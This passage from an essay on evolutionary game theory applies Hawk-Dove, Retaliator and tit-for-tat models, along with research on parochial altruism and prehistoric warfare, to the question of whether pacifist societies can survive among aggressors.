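Chen and colleagues also consider Doves who drive Hawks away when there are enough of them. If four Doves can expel one Hawk, a lone Hawk gets nothing and cannot invade. For many values of the costs, the population then becomes either all Doves or all Hawks, depending on how many of each it started with. This resembles the alliance of free communities that Manes imagined. Chen and colleagues compare it to buffaloes joining together to fight predators, so strict pacifists could act as these Doves do only if they could expel Hawks without violence.

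### From players to societies

In the basic game, Hawks and Doves belong to one population, and any player may meet any other. Two neighbouring peoples, however, can tell each other apart. Suppose that Highlanders contest prizes only with Lowlanders, and each people copies whichever of its own members do best. If fewer than 40 per cent of Lowlanders are Hawks, Highlanders do better as Hawks, so more of them become Hawks. Once more than 40 per cent of Highlanders are Hawks, Lowlanders do better as Doves, so more of them become Doves. A mixture of 40 per cent Hawks in each people is now unstable, and a small initial difference grows until one people always fights and the other always gives way.

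After that the violence stops, because the Hawks never meet resistance. The Highlanders earn 4 from every contest and the Lowlanders earn 0. A Lowlander who fought back would earn −3, so the arrangement lasts. The Lowlanders have suffered subjection without conversion, since they keep their peaceful customs but gain nothing from them.

Doves survive only because the game assumes they can retreat unharmed. In College of the Holy Cross teaching notes, a dove always loses the resource to a hawk but "never gets hurt". But a people driven off its fields may starve, and one that stays may face massacre or slavery. If a Dove loses an amount L whenever it meets a Hawk, the Hawks' share in the single-population game settles at V/(C − 2L). With V = 4 and C = 10, that share rises from 40 per cent when L is 0 to 50 per cent when L is 1 and 67 per cent when L is 2. When L reaches 3, a Dove loses as much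 by retreating from a Hawk as a Hawk loses on average by fighting another Hawk, and Doves die out. Maynard Smith and Price also found that Hawk became the best strategy when they considered making retreat as harmful as serious injury. They thought this would fit a species whose males fight only one battle in their lives, and a people facing extermination is in much the same position.

The assumption that all Hawks fight equally well also matters. A Hawk that wins a share *w* of its fights gains an average of V*w* − C(1 − *w*) per fight, which is positive when *w* is greater than C/(V + C), or about 71 per cent in the running example. A society that strong gains on average even from fighting other Hawks, so injuries do not limit it as they limit Hawks in the basic game. Weaker Hawks would do better to give way to it, as Doves do.

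Small numbers also favour Hawks, because a Hawk never has to fight itself. Suppose a region has ten societies, each meeting every other equally often, with the same prize and injury cost as before. When four of the ten are Hawks, Hawks still do better than Doves, since each Hawk meets only three other Hawks and six Doves. The two do equally well when five are Hawks, so the balance is at 50 per cent rather than 40. Chen and colleagues likewise found that Doves did slightly worse in smaller populations. Chance also matters more in a small population. A few bad harvests could wipe out the last peaceful societies in a region of ten, and the equation includes no way for them to return.

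Members of a society also share some of their gains and losses. *Altruism in groups* (Brunetti, El-Azouzi and Altman, 2014) changes the game so that each player acts for the average payoff of its whole group, while still meeting members of every group at random. For N groups of equal size, the rate of fighting is then V/C × (N − 1)/(N + 1). With two groups in the running example, it falls from 40 to about 13 per cent, because half of each group's contests are between its own members and the group bears both sides' losses. With ten groups, it is 33 per cent. This gives people a reason to avoid fighting those whose losses they share, but it gives two societies with separate gains and losses no reason to avoid fighting each other.

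People can change their strategy when they see it failing. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) notes that people have different knowledge and experience, follow different rules and revise them as events unfold. A Dove society that has lost two valleys may take up arms, and a Hawk society may give up raiding after one disastrous war, long before selection would have removed either. Learning may therefore bring a region to the mixture of Hawks and Doves much faster than conquest would. It may also lead to a different outcome, because people who can foresee the injuries have a reason to look for strategies other than these two.

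## Does readiness to hit back protect peace, and do pacifists weaken it?

Armed non-aggression has its own strategy in the Hawk-Dove game. A Retaliator shares the prize with anyone who keeps the peace and fights anyone who attacks. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, as before, the player choosing the row earns:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
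| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 | (V − C)/2 = −3 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 | V/2 = 2 |
| **Retaliator** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V/2 = 2 | V/2 = 2 |

A lone Hawk among Retaliators has to fight every time it meets one. It scores −3 on average, while Retaliators score 2 when they meet each other. Retaliators can therefore keep Hawks out of a large, freely mixing population, but Doves cannot.

But Retaliators cannot keep Doves out. A Dove among Retaliators shares every prize and earns 2, just as they do, and the two types behave identically as long as nobody attacks. The Doves' share of the population can therefore rise or fall by neutral drift. Because of this tie, Retaliator is not quite an evolutionarily stable strategy. It would be one if Retaliators earned even slightly more than Doves do from meeting a Dove.

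Drift matters because Hawks profit from Doves. Let *d* be the share of Doves in a population where everyone else is a Retaliator. A rare Hawk earns V from each Dove and (V − C)/2 on average from each Retaliator, while everyone else earns V/2. Hawks invade when

*d*V + (1 − *d*)(V − C)/2 > V/2,

which simplifies to *d* > C/(V + C). Here that is 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Below that level the population can include Doves at no cost to anyone. If the prize doubles to 8, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and if the injury cost doubles to 20 instead, it rises to 83 per cent. In a region of ten societies, one that turns to conquest does better than it did in peace only if at least seven of its nine neighbours are Doves.

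### Failed attacks can wear down the defenders

Hawks that fail to invade still change the population. A Dove that meets a Hawk gives way and earns 0, while a Retaliator fights and earns −3. As long as any Hawks remain, Retaliators do worse than Doves, even though the Retaliators are the ones that defeat the Hawks.

Suppose Hawks appear in a population with equal numbers of Doves and Retaliators, and make up 5 per cent of the total. Under the growth rule used for the Hawk-Dove game, the Hawks die out, but Doves then make up about 53 per cent of the population. After four such outbreaks, they make up about 65 per cent. In the fifth, Doves pass the threshold before the Hawks have died out, and the Hawks multiply until they reach 40 per cent of the population, as in the basic game. A lone Retaliator in that population would earn 0, less than everyone else, so Retaliators cannot return.

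The outcome depends on the starting mixture of Hawks, Doves and Retaliators. In the lecture notes *Evolutionary Game Theory*, James Holland Jones (2008) followed two populations with different starting mixtures. The one that began with equal numbers of the three types ended as two-thirds Doves and one-third Hawks, with no Retaliators. The other ended as 69 per cent Retaliators and 31 per cent Doves, with no Hawks.

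Even the second kind of ending may not last if players make mistakes. In the model in *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues, 2017), players sometimes acted out a strategy they had not chosen, so a would-be Retaliator might attack first or give way. With the assumed pattern of mistakes, Hawks took over if would-be Retaliators behaved as intended less than half the time. When mistakes were rarer, Retaliators could drive out Hawks, but Doves then displaced the Retaliators, and the population settled into a mixture of Hawks and Doves.

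All this holds only if fighting back leaves the defender worse off than giving way. If the prize is worth more than the injury, or if retreating does more harm than fighting, attacks make Retaliators more common instead.

The outcome also depends on whether attackers persist. Some bullies attack everyone but run away from anyone who resists. They can invade once Doves exceed half the population, a lower threshold than for Hawks, because bullies never get hurt. But a Retaliator that stands up to a bully takes the whole prize, while a Dove gets nothing, so an outbreak of bullying favours Retaliators over Doves. If Hawks sometimes back down from Retaliators instead of fighting, fighting back does better than giving way when Hawks back down in more than three meetings out of seven.

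### Tit for tat

The Retaliator has a counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma when the same players meet repeatedly. In the late 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated games. *Tit for tat*, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. It won against a field of 14. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 entries, many designed to beat tit for tat, and it won again. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it had the highest total score because it cooperated with most of the other programs and lost little to the aggressive ones.

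In a long game with the payoffs used earlier for two neighbouring societies, the average earnings per round are approximately:

| | Against an attacker | Against tit for tat | Against a pacifist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always attack** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always keep the peace** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A lone attacker among tit-for-tat players earns about 1, while they earn 3. When nobody attacks, pacifists do exactly as well as tit-for-tat players. Attackers can invade once pacifists exceed two-thirds of the population, or half with Axelrod's own payoffs, which gave 5 for attacking a peaceful partner. Unlike in the Hawk-Dove game, an attack hurts pacifists more than it hurts tit-for-tat players, because pacifists earn 0 and tit-for-tat players earn 1.

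Researchers have also played the repeated game as a "peace-war game", in which waging war uses up half a player's resources. Constant aggressors grew rich fastest among players who never fought back. Against several players who kept the peace until attacked, the aggressor fell behind while the others kept gaining from one another. Similarly, where opposing trenches on the Western Front faced each other for months, soldiers sometimes held their fire as long as the other side did and retaliated when a sniper killed one of their men.

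In a debate about pacifism on Econlib (2011), the economist Arnold Kling suggested that Switzerland plays tit for tat, since it is neutral if left alone and well armed to fight back if attacked. He also asked how aggressors would behave once they realised their opponents were pacifists, since peace while they expected resistance may be a poor guide to what they would do if they expected none.

His readers raised two good objections. One asked how a country can reply if the first blow is "total annihilation". Another pointed out that Belgium declared itself neutral in both world wars and Germany invaded it both times. Belgium had an army and used it, but it was much weaker than Germany. In the Hawk-Dove game, with the same numbers as before, an attacker that wins more than 86 per cent of its fights does better by fighting Retaliators than by sharing with them. Retaliation therefore protects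 peace among societies of roughly equal strength much better than it protects a small country from a large one.

### The cycle of war and peace

If reciprocators allow pacifists to spread, and pacifists allow attackers to spread, a population might cycle among the three strategies. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a finite population of attackers, tit-for-tat players and pacifists in which new players occasionally adopted a different strategy at random. The population moved from attackers to tit-for-tat players, then to pacifists and back to attackers.

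A single tit-for-tat player can't gain from attackers, but two or more gain from each other. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, one such player in a population of 100 attackers has a 1.3 per cent chance of its strategy eventually taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a strategy with no advantage. Once tit-for-tat has taken over, pacifists can spread by luck or because they don't have to keep track of what others did. Attackers then replace pacifists more easily than either earlier change happens, since an attacker among pacifists earns more than anyone else at every meeting.

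Imhof and colleagues found in 2005 that the population could spend almost all of its time at tit for tat. This is surprising because attacking is the only one of the three strategies where a single player who switches to another always does worse, so the usual theory of very large populations would favour it. On that result, peace lasts for long periods and ends in short bouts of violence, which is much better than permanent domination by attackers.

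The result depends on new strategies continuing to arise. Biologists call this mutation, and for a society it might mean trying a new policy. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) deducted a little from tit for tat's payoff for the effort of watching opponents. Attackers then took over permanently unless there was mutation, which could keep the population cycling among the three strategies, with a good deal of cooperation along the way. Any one of the six possible changes from one strategy to another was enough, such as attackers occasionally becoming pacifists. But attackers wiped out both other strategies when the deduction was too large and tit for tat players became pacifists too readily.

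Researchers disagree about whether mutation generally helps peace. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), moderate mutation rates produce a lot of cooperation even where its benefit only slightly exceeds its cost, partly because a varied community of cooperators resists attackers better than a uniform one. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped the usual assumption that every strategy is equally likely to turn into every other, and found less cooperation under the plausible alternatives they tried. For societies, which changes of strategy are likely depends on history. A pacifist people that can rearm within a few years of seeing a neighbour invaded is much less likely to start the violent part of the cycle than one that has forgotten how to make weapons.

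### Do pacifists live off other people's deterrence?

Critics often say that pacifists are safe only because other people are willing to fight. The economist Robert Murphy, in *On Pacifism (part I of III)*, discusses a world of Hawks, Doves and "Snapping Turtles", who spend their time preparing to retaliate. He accepts that a society of Doves is unstable in this model, and that with suitable payoffs everyone might become a Turtle. But he thinks the model does not fit the facts. If the present mixture of types were in balance, peaceful and violent people should do about equally well, but he thinks Doves plainly do better. He says that drug dealers and politicians die younger than schoolteachers and priests, and that the safest response to a mugging is to hand over the money. He adds that pacifists gain from being trusted.

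A reader replied that most teachers, and even many priests, are Turtles, since they would fight if they had to. Murphy's evidence shows that Doves live longer than Hawks, which hardly anyone doubts, but not that they live longer than Turtles. The reader also noticed that Murphy's Doves stay safe by not advertising that they are Doves. Muggers leave them alone because they might be Turtles, or because the police might come. In the reader's view, Doves "free ride on the majority of Snapping Turtles in their midst".

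The reader is right about the evidence, and the model explains why Doves might prosper in this way. In Murphy's version, a Turtle loses more to a Hawk than a Dove does, and the two do equally well otherwise, so Doves must do better than Turtles wherever there are any Hawks. Their prosperity is therefore no reason to reject the model. Another reader questioned this payoff, arguing that Turtles would sometimes frighten Hawks off. If they did so often enough, Turtles would do better than Doves, and pacifists would be worse off for their principles.

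Murphy's second essay, *On Pacifism (part II of III)* (2011), argues that pacifism becomes more practical as more people adopt it, because there will be fewer Hawks. An anonymous commenter replied that this follows only if the converts are Hawks, since attackers lose less when Turtles become Doves. The game supports the commenter. A lone Hawk earns −3 when everyone else is a Retaliator, 0.5 when half of them have become Doves, and 2, as much as everyone else, at the threshold of 71 per cent Doves. Converting Hawks works in the short run, but in the basic game they return to 40 per cent of the population unless something stops new ones from appearing.

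A small pacifist minority is far below that threshold and does the others no harm in the model, so the charge against it is about fairness. *On Pacifism (part III of III)* compares a pacifist who runs to a police station to one who escapes a mugger by jumping into a lake, knowing that the mugger can't swim. Murphy sees no hypocrisy in either, so long as the pacifist believes that the officers ought to resign. This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but it is less convincing about fairness, because a police officer, unlike a lake, may get shot. Murphy also imagines pacifist police who wear body armour and use nets and foam guns to restrain suspects without injuring them. That would let pacifists do some of their own protecting, but such equipment would not stop an army.

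The charge applies differently to whole societies. A pacifist in a city can pass for a Turtle, but a country cannot hide that it has no army. Suppose an aggressor can tell its neighbours apart, attacks only Doves and shares with Retaliators. It gets 4 from each Dove and 2 from each Retaliator, so it gains by attacking even if only one neighbour is a Dove. Retaliators who fight only for themselves do not protect that neighbour. A pacifist country can free-ride on others' deterrence only if they would defend it, or if the aggressor fears they might. Pacifists are not the only ones accused of free riding. One of Kling's readers called Switzerland itself a free rider, enjoying a peace "bought by the blood of others".

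### Does retaliation cause more fighting than it prevents?

Pacifists can answer that people who hit back also cause violence. Murphy decided never to carry a gun while living in rough neighbourhoods, because he thought a gun would make him more likely to stand up to insults and end up shooting someone. He would then have worried for the rest of his life that the dead person's family or friends might hunt him down. A commenter called Blackadder replied that a seat belt may also encourage reckless driving, but most people are still safer wearing one. Turtles can also take all the precautions Murphy recommends to Doves, such as alarms and watchdogs.

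Feuds are a more serious problem than overconfidence. In November 1971, an IRA bomb killed three people at the Red Lion pub in Belfast. A month later, loyalists bombed McGurk's Bar in the same city and killed fifteen. People in Northern Ireland came to speak of "tit-for-tat" killings, and most of the victims had not attacked anyone.

Tit for tat has this weakness. If two tit-for-tat players are at peace and one attacks by mistake, the other attacks in the next round, the first strikes back in the round after, and they keep alternating. Each now earns 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2 per round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore peace, or it may lead both to attack in the same rounds, which earns them 1 each. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, show that over an endless game the four combinations of peace and attack become equally common, however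 rare mistakes are. The average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.

A pacifist does not keep a quarrel going after a mistake. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, a pacifist playing against tit for tat earns about 2.95 per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn about 2 each. Pacifists are therefore right that refusing to retaliate stops feuds, but their advantage makes the free-rider problem worse. They no longer need luck to spread among people who retaliate, and attackers can then spread by exploiting them.

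Imhof and colleagues calculated the long-run result for large populations in which new strategies rarely arise. With only attackers and tit-for-tat players, the population spends practically all its time playing tit for tat, even when players make mistakes. When pacifists are added, it spends almost all its time attacking. This is nearly the opposite of their 2005 finding, and the main difference is that players now make mistakes.

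A little forgiveness helps. *Generous tit for tat* leaves some attacks unanswered, which ends most feuds early. Imhof and colleagues added it to a population of 10,000 that could also contain attackers, pacifists, ordinary tit for tat and a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. In their game, a player who keeps the peace loses 1 point and gives its partner a benefit. The table shows the long-run share of the population made up of unconditional attackers.

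| Benefit to the partner | No generous players | Forgive 1 attack in 10 | Forgive 1 in 3 | Forgive 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 36% | 95% | 98% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 46% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When peace brings only modest gains, forgiving one attack in ten keeps attackers down to about a third, while forgiving half is almost useless. Strict pacifists forgive every attack, so these figures are much better evidence for restrained retaliation than for giving up retaliation.

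In the lower rows, attackers lose mainly to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after earning one of the two higher payoffs and changes its move after one of the two lower ones. The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund had found in 1993 that it beat tit for tat in most simulations. If one of two such players attacks by mistake, the attacker gets a high payoff and attacks again, while the victim gets a low one and switches to attack. Both then get low payoffs and return to peace after two rounds of conflict.

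If a player using this strategy attacks a pacifist by mistake and meets no resistance, the player keeps attacking, so pacifists cannot spread through a population that uses the strategy. This is one reason peace in such a population is so stable. However, the strategy is weak against constant attackers, because its users offer peace every second round and the attackers take advantage each time.

Raids and reprisals usually alternate, and win-stay, lose-shift cannot correct its mistakes when players take turns. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in such games a strategy called Forgiver, which punishes an attack and then tries to restore peace, can hold out against attackers even when players make mistakes. Some players who always cooperate can coexist with it, but their numbers stay limited because the population also contains win-stay, lose-shift players, who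 exploit them.

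## Does competition between groups favour warlike ones?

Winning a war benefits everyone in the group, but only the fighters risk their lives. Each man does best if the others fight while he stays at home, and if every man reasons this way, nobody fights. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) therefore treats fighting for one's group as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

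Hostility to outsiders is also a disadvantage, because people who want nothing to do with their neighbours cannot trade with them or ask them for help in a bad year. Selection within a group should therefore work against both the willingness to fight and the hostility that starts fights.

One explanation for war is that self-sacrifice for one's own group and hostility to other groups each make the other advantageous. Choi and Bowles call this combination parochial altruism. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), they tested the idea by simulating foragers of the late Ice Age and the few thousand years after it.

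### Four types of people

Everyone in the simulation is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant.

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Gives to the group, is hostile to outsiders and fights them | Gives to the group, gains from peaceful contact, does not fight |
| **Non-altruist** | Gives nothing, is hostile to outsiders but will not risk death | Gives nothing, gains from peaceful contact, does not fight |

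An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. In a group of 26 adults, the altruist gets back less than 0.001, for a net loss of about 0.009. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or 0.026 if all 26 are tolerant. Parochial people gain nothing. People with higher payoffs have more children, so tolerant non-altruists do best in peacetime.

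Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial non-altruists can turn a meeting hostile but leave the fighting to others, and tolerant altruists make sacrifices for their group but never in battle.

### From a meeting to a war

In each generation, every group meets one other group, and the meeting goes through up to four steps:

1. It turns hostile with probability 1 − *t*₁*t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups. If both groups are 90 per cent tolerant, that is 19 per cent.
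2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
3. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. The side with more fighters either wins or has to settle for a draw.
4. If it wins, it also kills a share of the losing group equal to 2.5 times the difference in step 2. A difference of 40 percentage points is enough to kill everyone.

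Children of the winners then fill the empty places in both groups. Winning therefore spreads the winners' traits to the losers' land.

The simulation had 20 groups, each about the size of three forager bands once children and old people are included. A quarter of each new generation moved to another group at random. Children inherited the two traits separately, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist could have children of all four types. Choi and Bowles did this to avoid building in the link between altruism and hostility that they wanted to explain.

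### Two lasting regimes

The simulated population spent most of its time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of people were altruists, about 15 per cent were parochial, and only 4 per cent were both. About a quarter of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, around 85 per cent were altruists, around 85 per cent were parochial, and on average two-thirds were both. Three-quarters of meetings were hostile.

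Each regime tends to sustain itself. When most people are tolerant, most meetings are peaceful, and people who are hostile or generous have fewer children than those who are neither. When parochial altruists are common, hostile meetings are frequent, and groups with few fighters lose their land to groups with many.

A parochial altruist would have more children on average if they switched to another type, even though the switch would make their group less likely to win a war. Parochial altruists survive as a type because wars happen mainly between unequal groups. The losing group tends to have fewer parochial altruists than the winning group, and the winners' children take the losers' places.

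The population occasionally switched between peace and war, in both directions. A run of chance events could carry it past the tipping point, and the change from peace to war then took fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In Schmookler's process, the tribes cannot return to peace, because power can only spread among them. In the simulation, wars were most common when parochial altruists made up 40 to 70 per cent of the population. Above that level, groups were more evenly matched and fought less, so war did less to offset the disadvantage of being a fighter.

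The simulation therefore supports the claim that war can spread even though fighters lose by it, but not the claim that war, once established, is permanent. The peaceful regime is also weaker evidence that principled pacifists can thrive than it might seem, because most people in it are tolerant non-altruists, who make no sacrifices for anyone. Somebody who would die for their neighbours but refuses to kill is closer to a tolerant altruist, a type that is rare in both regimes.

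Larger groups and more migration reduced the number of parochial altruists and deaths in war, because they made the groups more alike. Killing more of the losers had the opposite effect. Choi and Bowles also tried a version in which the victorious fighters killed fewer people and had children with the survivors. This favoured parochial altruists even more, because the fighters themselves fathered the next generation.

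### How costly can attacking be and still spread?

*War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Lehmann and Feldman, 2008) uses equations instead of a simulation and splits warlike behaviour into two traits. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win. Each trait reduces the number of children a man can expect to have.

If the victors completely replace a defeated group, belligerence spreads when

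*c*/*b* < 2*w*(1 − *m*) / (*N*[1 − (1 − *m*)²]).

Here *c* is the fraction by which being belligerent reduces a man's expected number of children, and *b* is the increase in a group's chance of attacking if all its men are belligerent. The attacker wins with probability *w*, a fraction *m* of each generation moves to another group, and each group has *N* men and *N* women. The formula is approximate and works best for large groups.

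Suppose that attackers win half the time, and that a group of belligerent men is 10 percentage points more likely to attack in any generation. Belligerence then spreads only if it costs each man less than the following share of his expected children:

| Men in the group | 10% move away | 25% move away |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The limit also depends on the spoils. If a fifth of groups attack in each generation and the victors replace only half of a defeated group, the limit for 50 men and 10 per cent migration falls from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent. The spoils can be mates for the men or land on which the women can raise more children, and either is enough for belligerence to spread. A man's belligerence can spread even if he gains nothing himself, because his sisters may carry the same genes.

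Selection for bravery is at least twice as strong as selection for belligerence, because bravery helps a group in both attack and defence. Peoples who practise armed non-aggression would still benefit from brave men.

Choi and Bowles thought kinship unimportant in their simulation, since the groups were fairly large and people mated and migrated at random. Lehmann and Feldman disagree, because treating group members as unrelated in their equations greatly reduces selection for belligerence. They can both be right, because nobody in the simulation singles out relatives for help, but three-quarters of each generation stays where it was born, so members of a group share more ancestors with each other than with outsiders.

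The assumption that fathers control their sons' behaviour makes war spread more easily in the model, because a father loses less by risking a son than the son loses by risking himself. Letting sons decide could halve the selection for bravery. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* extends the model to other family members and explains that a mother, a father and the son may each favour a different level of participation.

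*The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) compares two ways of profiting from victory. The victors can settle the losers' land, or they can take food and other resources home and raise more children there. Unless migration is high, settling the land should select more strongly for attacking, because extra children raised at home compete with each other for the same places.

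Bravery can spread even in very large groups if the outcome of a battle depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, because one more brave man then matters as much in an army of thousands as in a band of twenty. If the outcome depends on the ratio of their efforts, one more brave man hardly matters in a large army, and selection for bravery weakens as groups grow.

These models describe small societies without states. In the news report *Tribal war drove human evolution of aggression* (2008), Lehmann said he did not think his work with Feldman helped explain wars between states.

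### When leaders gain more than followers

A group's members rarely share the gains and risks of war equally. *Leaders of war*, by Sankey, Hunt and colleagues, describes two earlier models that allow for this. In one, by Gavrilets and Fortunato, high-ranking members get more of the prize and fight harder for it. Low-ranking members fight less and can end up with more children than high-ranking ones. In the other, by Johnstone and colleagues, leaders decide whether to fight and followers must take part. Leaders who gain more or risk less than their followers start more fights, including some that leave the followers worse off.

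Sankey and colleagues combined the two approaches in a simulation that normally began with 200 groups of 20. Only the leader chose between Hawk and Dove, but everyone's fighting effort could evolve. When groups were small, encounters frequent and migration low, followers evolved to fight hard and leaders chose Hawk more often. Larger groups and more migration had the opposite effect. In this model, individual pacifists inside a violent society have more influence than in the others, because their refusal to fight can make war less attractive to its leaders. But rulers can punish refusal, as when First World War armies tried men for cowardice.

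Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik (2017), in *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, assume that each man joins a war only if he expects to gain. In their model, other things being equal, egalitarian groups are more likely to defeat despotic ones, even when the despotic ones are stronger, because men at the bottom of a very unequal group have little to gain from fighting. An egalitarian people that refuses to fight cannot use this advantage, and its equality may put it in more danger, since mass killing in the model is especially likely when the group under attack is the more egalitarian one.

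### How many people died in prehistoric wars?

Competition between groups can favour costly sacrifices only if groups compete often enough. In the model that Bowles published in 2009, a sacrifice can spread if it costs less than

2*ks*(*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*).

Suppose a group has a 28 per cent chance of fighting a war in a given generation (*k* = 0.28), and the loser of any war disappears. If half of the groups that fight lose, war causes 14 per cent of deaths. Suppose also that the effect of altruists on a group's chance of surviving a war is 0.5 (*s* = 0.5), that 5 per cent of genetic variation lies between groups instead of within them (*F* = 0.05), and that each group has 26 adults of one generation (*n* = 26). A sacrifice can then spread if it reduces a person's expected number of children by less than about 2.6 per cent. With a quarter as much war, the limit is about 0.6 per cent.

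The 14 per cent figure is Bowles's own estimate of the share of hunter-gatherer deaths caused by war. It is an average over 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic cases, which vary widely. The share was 46 per cent at one burial ground in Nubia, 3 per cent at another nearby, and zero at a site in Niger. Bowles counted as war any attack by several members of one group on one or more members of another, including ambushes and revenge killings.

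The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) gives a similar figure. Pinker drew partly on Bowles, according to What We Owe the Future's *How violent was the pre agricultural world* (2023), so his figure is not independent support. Much of his prehistoric data came from the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization*. In *Pinker's List* (2013), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson criticised these figures as exaggerated.

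The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and concluded that most were homicides. In 2013, Scientific American's *New Study of Foragers Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots* presented the result as evidence that war is a recent development. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that his argument required only that some groups sometimes fought and that groups with more altruists tended to win, not that war was the main cause of violent death.

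Bowles also gave reasons to think that Fry and Söderberg's sample understated prehistoric war. It left out settled hunter-gatherers, some of whom fought a great deal, and all 21 societies in it lived under states that tried to suppress fighting. Fry and Söderberg had objected that Bowles counted some deaths in conflicts with people who were not hunter-gatherers. He answered that this applied to two of his 23 cases, and that dropping them lowered his average only from 14 to 13 per cent.

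These are good replies, but a larger body of evidence has since produced much lower numbers. *Violence Before Agriculture*, a 2022 study summarised in an article in Works in Progress, used about 150 prehistoric hunter-gatherer sites, compared with 21 in Pinker's source. Bowles had assigned the Ache of Paraguay a war death rate of 30 per cent, but the study left them out, partly because loggers with guns had killed most of the victims. It estimated about 100 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, roughly a quarter of the rate implied by Pinker's figures.

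That corresponds to a little over 3 per cent of all deaths, and the researchers think that most were ordinary homicides. If so, war caused less than 2 per cent of deaths, compared with 3.6 per cent of the population each generation in the warlike regime of Choi and Bowles's simulation. The simulation could still fit this evidence if prehistoric populations spent much of their time in the peaceful regime, or if only a few regions were warlike.

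In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson pointed to another team's similarly low figure. The team had found that killings of all kinds accounted for about 2 per cent of deaths in the Old World Palaeolithic and the early Americas, far below the usual 15 to 25 per cent.

These estimates rest on little evidence from the period that matters most. The earliest undisputed evidence of war is about 13,700 years old, and only 154 of the 13,732 skeletons in the 2022 study are older than that. An arrow wound may leave no mark on bone, and a fractured skull does not show whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own. The evidence casts doubt on constant war among all early foragers, but it does not show that war was too rare to affect which groups survived.

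### Genes or customs?

Even frequent war would do little to spread genes for fighting if neighbouring groups were genetically almost the same, because replacing one group with another would hardly change the population's genes. This was the main reason biologists doubted such explanations, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works. Choi and Bowles pointed out that nobody had shown that the genes in their model exist. They added that teaching and experience can easily redirect people's hostility to outsiders.

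Most scholars now find the genetic reading implausible, according to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025). Another reading is that altruism and hostility change within a lifetime or over a few generations, as people live through war or peace. This would make the models more relevant to present-day societies and warlike habits easier to reverse.

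Böhm and colleagues tested this cultural reading in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured altruism by having participants divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. For parochialism, participants divided money between a member of their own group and one from a rival group, with nothing at stake for themselves. Earlier studies had usually inferred both attitudes from how much people gave up for others. A thoroughly selfish person gives nothing to either group, so that method could not show which group the person preferred.

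The first study, with 156 German students, checked that the measures were reasonably stable over two weeks. The second recruited 193 fans of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, who could keep their money or pay into a pool that helped their own side and took money from the other. The third gave 425 American Democrats and Republicans similar choices, but they could also help their own side without hurting the other.

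These studies supported two assumptions of the model. Altruism and parochialism were separate attitudes, though more generous people also tended to be less parochial. Each attitude helped to predict who would pay to harm the other side, and people who were both altruistic and parochial paid the most. But together with age and gender, the two attitudes explained only 12 per cent of the variation in these payments among the football fans and 4 per cent among the party supporters.

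Choi and Bowles's model also implies that conflict should make people both more altruistic and more parochial. The fourth study tested this among 111 Nyangatom, a people of south-western Ethiopia who often fight their neighbours. People near the border had taken part in more recent conflict than people living several days' walk inland. They were also more generous to other Nyangatom, but no more parochial. Nearly everyone in both places favoured their own people over the enemy group to about the same degree.

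In the fifth study, 236 Americans each made choices about two pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. The researchers chose the pairs that each person saw as having the most and the least conflict. Participants were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair, but no more altruistic. Each of the two studies therefore found only one of the two predicted changes. Neither could establish the direction of cause, since generous Nyangatom, for example, may be more willing to join in fighting.

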